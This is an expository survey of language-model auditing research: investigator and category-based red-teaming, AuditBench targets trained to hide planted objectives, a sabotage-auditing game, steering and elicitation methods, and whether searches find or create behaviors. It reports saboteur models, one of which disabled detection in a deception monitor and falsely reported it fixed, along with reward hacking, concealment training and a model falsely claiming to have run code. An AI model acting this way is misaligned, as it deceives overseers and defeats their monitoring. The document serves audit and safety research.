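Transluce trained investigator models to write realistic prompts in ordinary language for Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, according to the lab's profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. The investigators found previously unknown behaviors, including replies that encouraged self-harm after a seemingly ordinary message. In one case described by Schwettmann, the investigator wrote as a depressed and anxious user, and Qwen recommended self-injury. To learn which features of such a prompt mattered, Transluce varied them one at a time and measured how the reply changed. Schwettmann acknowledged that the method finds situations that elicit a behavior but does not estimate how likely those situations are in real use.

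### Gaps in the judge's rubric

The judge's scores are the investigator's reward, so the investigator also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Li and colleagues saw this when they targeted the opening words of a compliant reply, and they added a second model to check that the whole reply was harmful. Transluce had the same problem on a larger scale in *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalog of unexpected behaviors in six open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the automated search exploited such errors, especially when the real behavior was hard to elicit.

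To close the gaps, the researchers split each rubric into yes-or-no questions. People then labeled transcripts the search had found, and a language model revised the rubric until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the labels. Reviewing what the search finds is a good idea for any audit of this kind, because a random sample of replies would contain few of the odd cases that optimization produces.

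For *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury and colleagues compared evolving prompts toward a behavior, using access to the model, with generating and testing prompts in large numbers. They collected more than 175,000 transcripts and grouped the prompts into over 1,300 patterns. The behaviors range from inventing a user's name to encouraging suicide. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about a lifeboat dilemma in Russian, for unknown reasons. The researchers then sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behavior appears. Some appeared in 1% of replies and others in almost all of them. These rates apply to the prompts in the catalog, which the search selected because they produced these behaviors.

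### Searching for categories of ordinary questions

Even a fluent prompt's effect can depend on its exact wording, and users may never type that prompt. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of questions that often lead to bad replies. A category is a short description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If many different questions in a category lead to bad replies, a user's new question in that category probably will too.

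The method needs one model that writes plausible categories and another that writes plausible questions for a given category. To train them, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million questions from public datasets and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten attributes of each, covering topic, tone, style and format. Any subset of one question's attributes defines a category that contains at least that question. The researchers built four categories per question, with one to four attributes each, and fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on this data.

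They also trained a reward model for each of 12 principles from an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." The reward model assigns a score $r(x, y)$ to a question and its reply, and a higher score means a worse violation. The score of a category $c$ is the average over $k = 16$ questions:

$$R_{\text{mean}}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x_i, y_i)$$

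A filter model can exclude questions that openly ask for bad behavior. Any question that fails the filter receives the lowest possible reward, so the search has to find innocent questions that still lead to violations.

Rahn and colleagues search the categories with two algorithms. *Category-level RL* applies the policy gradient to the model that writes categories, with the average reward of the other categories in the group as the baseline. They used the score of the highest-scoring question in each category as the reward, because this led to categories with better average scores than rewarding the average did. The model that writes questions stays fixed, so it keeps writing the kind of question that people ask in a given category and can't learn to write tricks.

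*Query-category iteration* trains nothing during the search. It repeats three steps:

1. Keep the five questions with the worst replies so far.
2. Ask Claude 3.7 Sonnet what these questions have in common, and make the answer the new category.
3. Write new questions from parts of that category and from random categories, test them on the target, and return to step 1.

Each round uses 240 questions. If the category has four attributes, 48 questions come from single attributes, 48 from pairs, 48 from triples, 48 from the full category and 48 from random categories. Dropping attributes shows which ones matter, because questions that lack an important attribute tend to score poorly and fall out of the top five. The researchers ran 15 searches in parallel because a single search quickly settles near its starting point.

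Both algorithms had a budget of 102,400 questions to the target per run, enough to score 6,400 categories. The comparison was a random search that draws categories from the untrained generator, which imitates waiting for the failures to appear in ordinary use. Each cell in the table gives the score of the best category from random search, category-level RL and query-category iteration, in that order, averaged over three runs:

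| Target | AI supremacy | Illegal activity | Religious discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 / 11.7 / 10.9 | −2.3 / 3.2 / 1.6 | −0.9 / 4.8 / 5.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.9 / 11.4 / 9.9 | −2.3 / 2.2 / 0.4 | −1.6 / 2.3 / 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.5 / 10.2 / 10.3 | −2.7 / 1.9 / 1.3 | −1.3 / 2.2 / 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.5 / 10.9 / 10.1 | −1.6 / 2.4 / 2.1 | −1.7 / 2.6 / 2.8 |

Both algorithms beat random search in every case. Category-level RL scored higher in seven of the 12 cases and query-category iteration in five, though some of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Query-category iteration got good results with fewer questions, which matters if the target is expensive to run.

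These scores are not violation rates. The reward models learned from pairs of question-and-reply examples which one was worse, using the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{first is worse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

For GPT-4.1 Mini and religious discrimination, category-level RL raised the best score from −1.7 to 2.6. The reward model would assign a probability of almost 99% that a reply with the second score is worse than one with the first. This doesn't show that either reply breaks the principle. To measure a violation rate, a developer has to choose a score threshold for violations and check it against human judgment. The researchers also ran this comparison without the filter, so the highest-scoring categories may include questions that openly ask for bad behavior.

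### What the category searches found

With the filter on, the searches found failures that could plausibly occur in real use. GPT-4.1 Mini often recommended illegal contraband when asked for lists of prison survival tools, though one of the three example replies contained only harmless advice. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested several kinds of fraud when asked for "grey market" car businesses, although the term refers to unofficial but legal trade. Llama-3.1-8B often predicted that AI would rule or eliminate humanity when asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology.

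Other findings are more debatable. When asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote fondly about a childhood in China. This breaks the principle that the assistant should not imply it has a life history, but a user who wants a chatty holiday essay may expect an invented narrator. As with the natural triggers in image classifiers, the behavior is real, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

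The categories also show how harmless attributes can combine to make violations more likely. Rahn and colleagues note that Llama's predictions were much more likely to include AI supremacy when the question was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. They suspect that training on separate collections of examples teaches models accidental links between format, language and content. Violations became less common when they removed or changed attributes of the categories they had found.

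A category serves as the predicate in Hubinger's 2019 formula. Rahn and colleagues can estimate the formula's second factor, the rate of misbehavior among inputs that match the predicate, by writing questions in the category and running the target on them, as long as the generator can produce such questions.

The search rewards only the violation rate within a category, regardless of how common the category is. Category-level RL tends to add attributes during training, sometimes ten or more, and each one makes the category rarer. Suppose each attribute is independently true of 20% of real questions. A category with four attributes and a 30% violation rate would produce about 480 violations per million questions. One with ten attributes and a 90% violation rate would produce about 0.09 per million, yet it would earn a higher reward. In one unfiltered run, category-level RL kept adding attributes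 until GPT-4.1 Mini swore at the user in Spanish. Query-category iteration limits the number of attributes, so its categories are usually broader.

For the insecure coder, a successful category search could return the trigger in plain words: "The query asks for code. The query mentions a live product." The auditor would still have to suspect insecure code to train the reward model, and the public questions would have to mention live products often enough for the generator to suggest them. The method would almost certainly miss a trigger that was a password or a string of rare tokens, because it searches only the kinds of questions people already ask.

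## How these methods fare on models with planted behaviors

Steering a model, fine-tuning it or training an investigator against it takes more work than asking it questions, so auditors need to know when the extra work helps. They can compare these methods on models with planted behaviors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to hack its reward, meaning to get high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams of human auditors found the objective.

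People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play it instead. An agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use tools that interpret its activations. In one run, an agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it. A single agent won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

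If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but pooling them would still require a way to pick the right answer out of the wrong ones. Anthropic had also used the same game to develop the agents, so the scores may not carry over to other models. The most useful tools were interpretability and training data search, which outside auditors rarely have.

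### How AuditBench works

AuditBench has 56 target models, so the results depend less on the peculiarities of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, and made four versions for each of 14 behaviors. They planted each behavior in two ways:

- **Transcripts.** The model trains on 3,000 conversations in which another model acts out the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
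- **Synthetic documents.** The model trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behavior. It reads descriptions of the behavior but sees no demonstrations.

They also trained target models not to confess, using two methods. An automated attacker first coaxed confessions out of a model playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrote these replies to remove the admissions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the target on the rewritten replies. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) also trains it away from the original confessions, and the resulting models confess less often.

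The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now over a year old. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if a judge model found that any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every target with each of 13 configurations. These are some of the results:

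| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user-turn sampling or prefilling, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are simple. Text completion has the model continue raw text without chat formatting, user-turn sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the first words of its reply. They helped only when scaffolded, meaning a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent received all the results.

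The overall figures average over large differences between training methods. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its average over all four groups was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. On the hardest group, trained on transcripts with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

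A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's odd behavior can easily generate another such document. Text completion may therefore depend on memorized training data, as Microsoft's scanner does.

The five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with SFT. With KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points for both ways of planting the behavior.

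### Why good evidence may not help an agent

On one group of models, the agent discovered a hidden skepticism toward AI regulation in eight of 16 runs with sparse autoencoder features and one of 16 without them. The features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the tool helped little overall. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found several causes.

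In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, a useful tool, the agent never used it. Agents also prefilled replies with words that the target would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read summaries of Petri's conversations questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with summaries discovered excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but discovered the animal-welfare behavior in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Honesty steering did more harm because the steered models often falsely confessed to misalignment, and the agent followed up on these confessions.

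Even an agent that looks at the right evidence may fail to interpret it. One planted behavior was to hardcode the expected test results for impossible programming problems. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. It is much easier to check whether evidence fits a known behavior than to identify an unknown behavior from it. When researchers test a new tool, a judge that is given the answer may therefore find strong evidence in output that an auditor can't interpret. A more capable agent might interpret more of that output.

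### A better-built honesty vector

The poor result for honesty steering depended on how the steering was done. The original tool used a vector from a single pair of replies and applied it equally to every token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) instead built the vector from 50 scenarios. In each, the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a database vulnerability in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Two versions of the prompt differ only in whether they tell the model to report truthfully or to deflect.

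A simple classifier then learns a direction $v$, of length one, that separates the activations behind honest and dishonest replies, and a boundary $m$ between them. Let $\rho = h \cdot v$ be the position of a token's activation $h$ along that direction. One of the two new methods changes only tokens on the dishonest side:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + 2\alpha\,(m-\rho)\,v & \text{if } \rho < m \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

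With $\alpha = 1$, this reflects the activation across the boundary. If $m = 0$, a token at −2 moves to 2, one at −0.1 moves to 0.1, and one at 1 stays there. The researchers used $\alpha = 4$, which would move the token at −2 to 14. The other method moves every token below the boundary to the same target value.

With these tools, the AuditBench agent found the hidden behavior in roughly 83% to 91% of runs on the document-trained models. Herbster and colleagues report 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The current version of AuditBench implies a lower figure for the original tool, about 29% on the SFT models, but the improvement is large either way. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new vector from the effect of steering only some tokens.

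Scaffolded text completion had already reached 83% to 87% on the same kinds of models without access to their activations, so the better vector makes steering about as good as the best plain method. This result covers only the half of AuditBench where plain methods already work. It leaves out the transcript-trained models, where a new tool would be most valuable.

It also doesn't show whether the new vector still produces false confessions. Every truthful reply in the vector's training scenarios admits a mistake, so the vector could push a model toward admitting things in general. The vector also raised Llama's score from 54% to between 76% and 81% on a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, which is some evidence against this. Steering a model that has nothing to confess would test for false confessions directly.

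### Ten guesses and no clean models

AuditBench cannot provide that test, because every target has a planted behavior and nine wrong guesses out of ten don't lower the agent's score. An agent that always included flattery, deference and self-promotion among its ten guesses would be right about three of the 14 behaviors, or 21% of the targets, without talking to any of them. The agent evidently didn't do this, since it named deference in only 17 of 64 runs when it used chat alone. Still, a success rate of 58% doesn't mean that 58% of the agent's accusations are correct. The earlier auditing agents had a similar problem. In one run that Anthropic labeled a win, the final report listed more than 139 behaviors.

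The sandbagging game showed how easily auditors can accuse honest models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also included harmless models, two of the five it audited. The researchers made the other three by taking a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work and training copies of it on the actions of a model instructed to sabotage that work. They left the instructions out of the training data and did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

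Anthropic's automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman then had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs. Bowman classified all five correctly, with over 97% confidence that each saboteur was one and less than 50% confidence that each harmless model was. The auditor's own summaries and average scores identified only one saboteur.

The auditor had collected good evidence against the other two, but averaging hid it because even the harmless models behaved erratically. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for misaligned or bizarre behavior. In one conversation from the game, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored other AI models for deception. The saboteur made the detection functions return empty lists and reported that the program was fixed. Bowman missed a simpler clue. When the researchers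 gave one saboteur the opening "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

Two harmless models are too few to estimate this procedure's false-positive rate. The game shows that a person can recover evidence that an automated summary leaves out, but not how well the same audit would work on a model that hides its intentions or recognizes the test.

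### Methods that AuditBench does not include

None of the 13 configurations in AuditBench uses a gradient search for inputs, a learned perturbation like MELBO's, noise added to the weights, or an investigator trained by reinforcement learning. The steering vectors are contrastive, so they aren't found by optimization either. AuditBench therefore provides no evidence that optimization does worse than plain prompting.

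A direct comparison would also be hard to set up, because GCG needs a target output. The AuditBench agent starts without a suspected one, and behaviors such as flattery have no fixed wording. Methods like GCG might be more useful in a second stage, to check an agent's ten guesses.

Kane and colleagues tested their limited fine-tuning in roughly this role. They chose seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B that clearly showed their planted behavior, and trained each on 200 examples of a related but different behavior. For the model that was skeptical of AI laws, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment. When they trained 10% to 20% of the adjustable weights, all seven models took up the new behavior more readily than the original Qwen model did.

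Kane and colleagues also built five small models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. Ten plain attacks, half of them prefills and half requests to play another character, elicited the misbehavior from these models no more often than from clean controls. But fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished every model from its control. They did not measure how often this method gives false positives or misses a behavior.

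### Behaviors that the auditors did not plant

It isn't clear whether planted behaviors are easier or harder to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. They may be easier to find because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's representations, and interpretability tools can often detect the change. A tendency that developed over months of varied training may be more spread out. But planted behaviors may be harder to find because researchers also train models not to admit to them, while a model that developed a bad behavior by accident may never have learned to conceal it.

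AuditBench itself contained an accident of this sort. Some early target models continued past the end of a reply and wrote the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed this only when they had another model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behavior, and it appeared in about 20% of them. A data error in the KTO training had caused it: on average, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The agents' task was to name the planted behavior, so correctly reporting this one would not have counted as a success.

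Censored Chinese models provide a larger test. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often answered falsely but sometimes correctly, so they evidently had some of the knowledge. The researchers compiled over 1,500 facts from an uncensored model's answers and counted how many each method recovered.

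Text completion worked well again. The raw text contained a censored answer from a "Chinese AI," a criticism of that answer, and a lead-in to a reply from an "Unbiased AI," which the model then wrote. Putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the prompt also worked, as did fine-tuning on honest replies about other subjects. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts before this fine-tuning and 73% after it. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model. The first two methods also made three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, considerably more truthful, but no method eliminated false answers.

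Both Qwen3 models scored worse with user-turn sampling, the second-best tool on AuditBench, than with ordinary questioning. The user messages the smaller model wrote were too short to reveal anything. The larger model usually finished the user's message and then wrote a censored answer to it. In AuditBench, by contrast, some targets wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which was the trigger for one of the planted behaviors. The method's success there may depend on the model having learned from a narrow set of conversations.

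Text completion probably worked on the two kinds of models for different reasons. PRISM-4 had been trained on documents describing its own behavior. The Qwen models had presumably learned the facts from ordinary text and learned to withhold them mainly in conversations, so removing the chat format weakened the censorship. Much of the improvement from the other methods may also come from disrupting the censorship rather than encouraging honesty. Filling the context with random chat also made the answers more truthful, as did fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions.

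This is only a partial test of naturally acquired behavior, because the models' developers deliberately trained in the censorship, even though the researchers didn't plant it. The researchers also knew which subjects to ask about, so they were recovering withheld facts rather than discovering an unknown tendency.

Kane and colleagues tested behaviors that developers presumably never wanted. An automated prompt search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behavior and compared the effect of training only 5% of the adjustable weights with that of training all of them. Training 5% produced 64% of the full effect for the false claims and none of it for the other two behaviors.

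The agreement between two very different methods is encouraging, but safety training may have made the model resist anger and drug advice in particular, which would also slow learning. A second test avoids this problem. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, and it needed a smaller share of the weights to learn to do so than to learn to answer in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence.

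## Did the search find the behavior or create it?

Fine-tuning can teach a model the behavior an auditor is looking for. A search over prompts or activations doesn't change the weights, but it raises a similar problem, called the expressiveness objection. If a search can force any output from any model, its success is no evidence about the model under audit.

### Facts from a random network

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested the objection on BERT, an early language model that fills gaps in sentences. Researchers had been testing how many facts BERT could fill in, using sentences such as "Dante was born in ___", and had raised its score by optimizing the wording. Zhong and colleagues replaced the wording with vectors that need not correspond to any words. They tuned the vectors on up to 1,000 known facts of each kind, such as other people's birthplaces,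 and tested them on new ones. Handwritten prompts got 31.1% of the new facts right, the token search AutoPrompt 42.2%, and the tuned vectors 48.6%.

"Factual Probing Is [MASK]" also reports running the same searches on a copy of BERT with random weights, which contains no facts. The tuned vectors still produced some correct answers, so the search must have picked these up from its examples. It did this mostly by finding vectors that made the network give the most common answer every time, which works well when one answer dominates, as "Antarctica" did for 72% of the questions about continents.

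AutoPrompt, which has to use real tokens, got nothing right on the random network. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, warns that optimized prompts in general can retrieve facts from random models, but in this experiment only the vectors did. Text searches have a milder form of the problem. Given AutoPrompt's prompt for positions people had held, the trained BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test.

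### How much output a search can dictate

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023) measured how much control a search has over trained models. They put up to ten optimized tokens in front of Wikipedia passages and tried to force a chosen next token. They succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the model's 75 most likely candidates. With targets drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, they still succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7B. They didn't try to force outputs longer than one token.

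In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) changed activations instead of text to make models output strings of random tokens, which no model has any tendency to produce. By changing the activations at a single token position, Fort could, half the time, dictate about 24 tokens of output from the smallest Pythia model and about 128 from one with 1.4 billion parameters.

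Counting bits makes these results comparable. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, and so does each number in an activation vector.

| What the search could change | Bits available | Output it could force | Bits in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens of text, Falcon-7B | 160 | 1 token, 46% of the time | 16 |
| 8 tokens of text, Pythia-70M | 125 | 1 token | 16 |
| 1 token's activations, Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 24 tokens | 380 |
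| 1 token's activations, Pythia-1.4B | 32,768 | 128 tokens | 2,000 |

In every row, the search had at least eight times as many bits available as it could control. Activation searches look much stronger than text searches mainly because they have many more bits.

This suggests a reply to the objection, which is that a find counts as evidence when the intervention carries less information than the behavior it produces. If a search can choose among $2^k$ interventions, a model that decodes greedily can give at most $2^k$ different replies. Suppose the target is a random string of $b$ bits. The chance that any of the interventions produces it is then at most

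$$2^{\,k-b}$$

With 30 bits of intervention and 100 bits of target, the bound is less than one in $10^{21}$. If the search succeeds anyway, something in the model must favor that string. With more bits in the intervention than in the target, the bound is useless.

This count should include only the bits that the search fits to the behavior. Otherwise a steering vector would always fail, since its 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each hold more information than any reply an auditor is likely to read. Mack and Turner searched for vectors that caused the largest change downstream, without specifying a behavior, and a person then read the replies from 100 vectors. Picking the best of 100 contributes less than 7 bits, which is far too little to account for "I HATE YOU," so the phrase must have come from the model, as in fact it did.

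### Compression as a test

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned the same idea into a test of whether a model has memorized a text, with copyright disputes in mind. One earlier definition counts a text as memorized if any prompt makes the model output it. A request to repeat the text meets that definition every time. The *adversarial compression ratio* depends on how short the prompt can be:

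$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^{*}|}, \qquad x^{*} = \arg\min_{x}\,|x| \ \text{ such that } M(x) = y$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the text in tokens and $M(x)$ is the output of model $M$ for the prompt $x$ under greedy decoding. The text counts as memorized if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which Schwarzschild and colleagues set at 1. The "repeat after me" prompts that Li and colleagues' investigators settled on fail this test because they are always longer than the text they elicit.

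The researchers look for the shortest prompt by running GCG with five random tokens. If it succeeds, they start again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. GCG can miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one.

In one example, the search could add tokens to a request asking Llama-2-7B-Chat for a famous quote. It needed only two, "Iron" and "imper," to get the saying that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius." The saying has 16 words, or roughly 25 tokens, so the ratio of output tokens to added tokens is about 12. There are about a billion possible pairs of tokens, so two tokens can carry about 30 bits, while 25 random tokens would carry about 370. The fragment "imper" reveals the first word, but the other 15 had to come from the model.

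When the model was instructed by a system prompt not to give famous quotes, it apologized and refused, but a new search with that instruction in place found another short string that produced the quote. For texts published after the model's training, the search found no prompt shorter than the text itself that would reproduce it.

An auditor would like a test with these properties for dispositions, but a disposition has no single text. For the insecure coder, the auditor could look for the shortest prompt that leads to any vulnerable query, but "write an injectable query" is short and works on every competent coding model. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge a similar exception in the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which produces a very long output that nobody would call memorized. They set such prompts aside because their main concern is creative works. An auditor can't do that, because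 a disposition is much more like counting, where the model follows a rule, than like reciting a text.

The test can also reject a real backdoor. The multi-agent arrangement that triggers Wang and Mannby's backdoor may take more tokens to describe than the vulnerable line of code it leads to, so the ratio could fall below 1.

A second model would provide a better threshold. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest comparing the ratio with how well a language model that never saw the text can compress it. For a disposition, the auditor could compare the lengths of the shortest prompts that succeed on the target and on a reference model. If the target needs two tokens and the reference model needs twelve, the target already contains about 150 bits that the prompt had to supply to the reference model. This comparison works only if the search finds short prompts equally well for both models.

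### Tilting the model's own distribution

Another way to answer the objection is to keep the elicited reply close to what the model would write anyway. *BLOOM-WILT* does this by extending the auditing tool described in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). That tool starts from a description of a behavior. A language model invents scenarios that might bring out the behavior and plays the user in each, and a judge scores the resulting conversations.

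The extension, WILT, has two parts. One, G-PAIR, lets the model that plays the user revise its strategy after seeing how earlier attempts scored. The other is LogitTilt. For every token of the target's reply, it computes the model's ordinary distribution $p$ and a second distribution $p_b$, which the same model has when a system prompt asks for the behavior and a short opening commits the reply to it. It then gives each candidate token $v$ a probability proportional to

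$$p(v)\;p_b(v)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the model replies as usual, and a larger $\beta$ gives the behavior more weight. Before drawing each token, the program removes every candidate whose ordinary probability is below $10^{-4}$.

Suppose the behavior is talking about goblins, and the reply so far is "Browning is a fascinating." With $\beta = 1$, and leaving out all other tokens, three candidates might compare like this:

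| Next token | Ordinary probability | Probability when asked for goblins | Probability after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaction | 60% | 1% | 29% |
| tale | 5% | 30% | 71% |
| goblin | 0.005% | 60% | removed |

The floor blocks the word "goblin" but allows "tale," which becomes the most likely choice. After "a fascinating tale of," the word "goblins" may well clear the floor.

The main experiment tried to get Qwen3.5-4B to encourage self-harm in 100 three-turn scenarios. Behavior presence is the judge's average score on a ten-point scale, written as a percentage, so it is not the share of bad replies. A harmless reply gets about 10%. The other columns give the probabilities that the unmodified model assigns to the replies' tokens.

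| Method | Behavior presence | Average token probability | Geometric mean | Least probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bloom, best of 8 attempts | 51.0% | 51.1% | 27.5% | 0.000018% |
| Adversarial text added to the user's message | 31.7% | 51.5% | 28.0% | 0.0000023% |
| G-PAIR alone | 66.2% | 51.4% | 27.6% | 0.0000029% |
| Fixed bias toward related words | 64.7% | 50.4% | 24.8% | 0.000017% |
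| LogitTilt alone | 99.5% | 54.4% | 37.1% | 0.013% |
| WILT | 100.0% | 56.0% | 40.0% | 0.012% |

The tilted replies score far higher than the others, and their tokens are also more probable on average, partly because multiplying the two probabilities favors tokens that were already likely. Ordinary sampling has no probability floor, so it occasionally draws a much rarer token than LogitTilt can. The result also held when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same conversations, with LogitTilt falling only to 96.0% while G-PAIR fell to 55.4%.

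The best evidence that LogitTilt found behavior the models already had comes from plain sampling. For six combinations of model and behavior, *BLOOM-WILT* reports how many ordinary replies it took before the best of them scored as high, on average, as one tilted reply. The median was 48.5, and the range ran from 11 to 898, the highest being for self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B. Picking the best of 898 replies favors those the judge mistakenly scored too high, so the true number may be somewhat higher, but these models evidently produce such replies without any tilt.

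### Goblins in a chemistry answer

The experiments used a harmless behavior, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, as a control. ChatGPT had picked up this quirk in training. Plain Bloom found almost no trace of it in the four models tested.

| Model | Presence, plain | Presence, LogitTilt | Average token probability, plain | Average token probability, LogitTilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.4% | 90.3% | 65.6% | 71.1% |
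| Phi-4-mini | 13.0% | 87.8% | 54.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.9% | 98.3% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.3% | 10.5% | 70.4% | 65.6% |

In one conversation, a culinary student asked Llama for a rigorous explanation of the reaction that browns food. The reply compared the chemistry to the social life of a goblin tribe, and its tokens had an average probability of 74%.

*BLOOM-WILT* presents this result as a sign of the method's flexibility, but it should be a warning to auditors. On Llama, LogitTilt scored 99.4% for self-harm encouragement and 90.3% for goblins, so a high score alone is weak evidence of a hidden disposition. The count of ordinary samples would help, but the six combinations it covers do not include goblins. If Llama mentions goblins in one chemistry answer in a thousand, LogitTilt found a rare quirk, but if the rate is one in a trillion, it created the behavior for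 all practical purposes.

Token probabilities can't settle this, because a reply made of likely tokens can still be unlikely. In a hypothetical 200-token answer, 190 tokens each have a probability of 60% whatever the subject. At the other ten, the model continues with chemistry 95% of the time and turns to goblins 5% of the time. The average token probability is 62% for the answer that stays with chemistry every time and 57% for the one that turns to goblins every time. The geometric means are 61% and 53%. The chemistry answer is $19^{10}$, or about six trillion, times as likely, even though these averages differ only slightly and every token is far above the floor.

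If the goblin answer needed only one such turn, and everything after it followed naturally, the model would give it about once in 20 tries. The answer's average token probability would be almost the same as with ten turns. A minimum probability for each token limits how unlikely any one token can be, but not how many somewhat unlikely tokens a reply can contain.

Gemma's low score is also hard to interpret. Gemma may be less inclined than the other models to talk about goblins, or it may be harder to steer. *BLOOM-WILT* leans toward the second explanation. LogitTilt also reached only 47.4% for self-harm encouragement on Gemma, possibly because Gemma sometimes refused even when the system prompt asked for the behavior. A low score after a failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

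### Controls that separate finding from making

The most useful control is to run the same search, with the same budget, on a reference model. For steering, auditors can add control vectors matched for their effect on the model. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models given one of ten quirks through a hidden system prompt. The scores clearly separated nine of the ten from the same model without the prompt. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was about as common in the ordinary model. Comparison with a reference model can therefore miss a behavior that both models share, which is a serious limitation if every available reference model had similar training.

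A reference model can also show how much of a result to discount. Zhong and colleagues excluded every fact that a simple statistical model, or a BERT retrained from random weights, could predict from the examples used in the search. On the remaining facts, AutoPrompt's lead over handwritten prompts shrank from 11.1 to 2.4 percentage points, and the tuned vectors' lead shrank from 17.5 to 8.7. So the tuned vectors did recover knowledge that handwritten prompts had missed, but much less than their overall score suggested.

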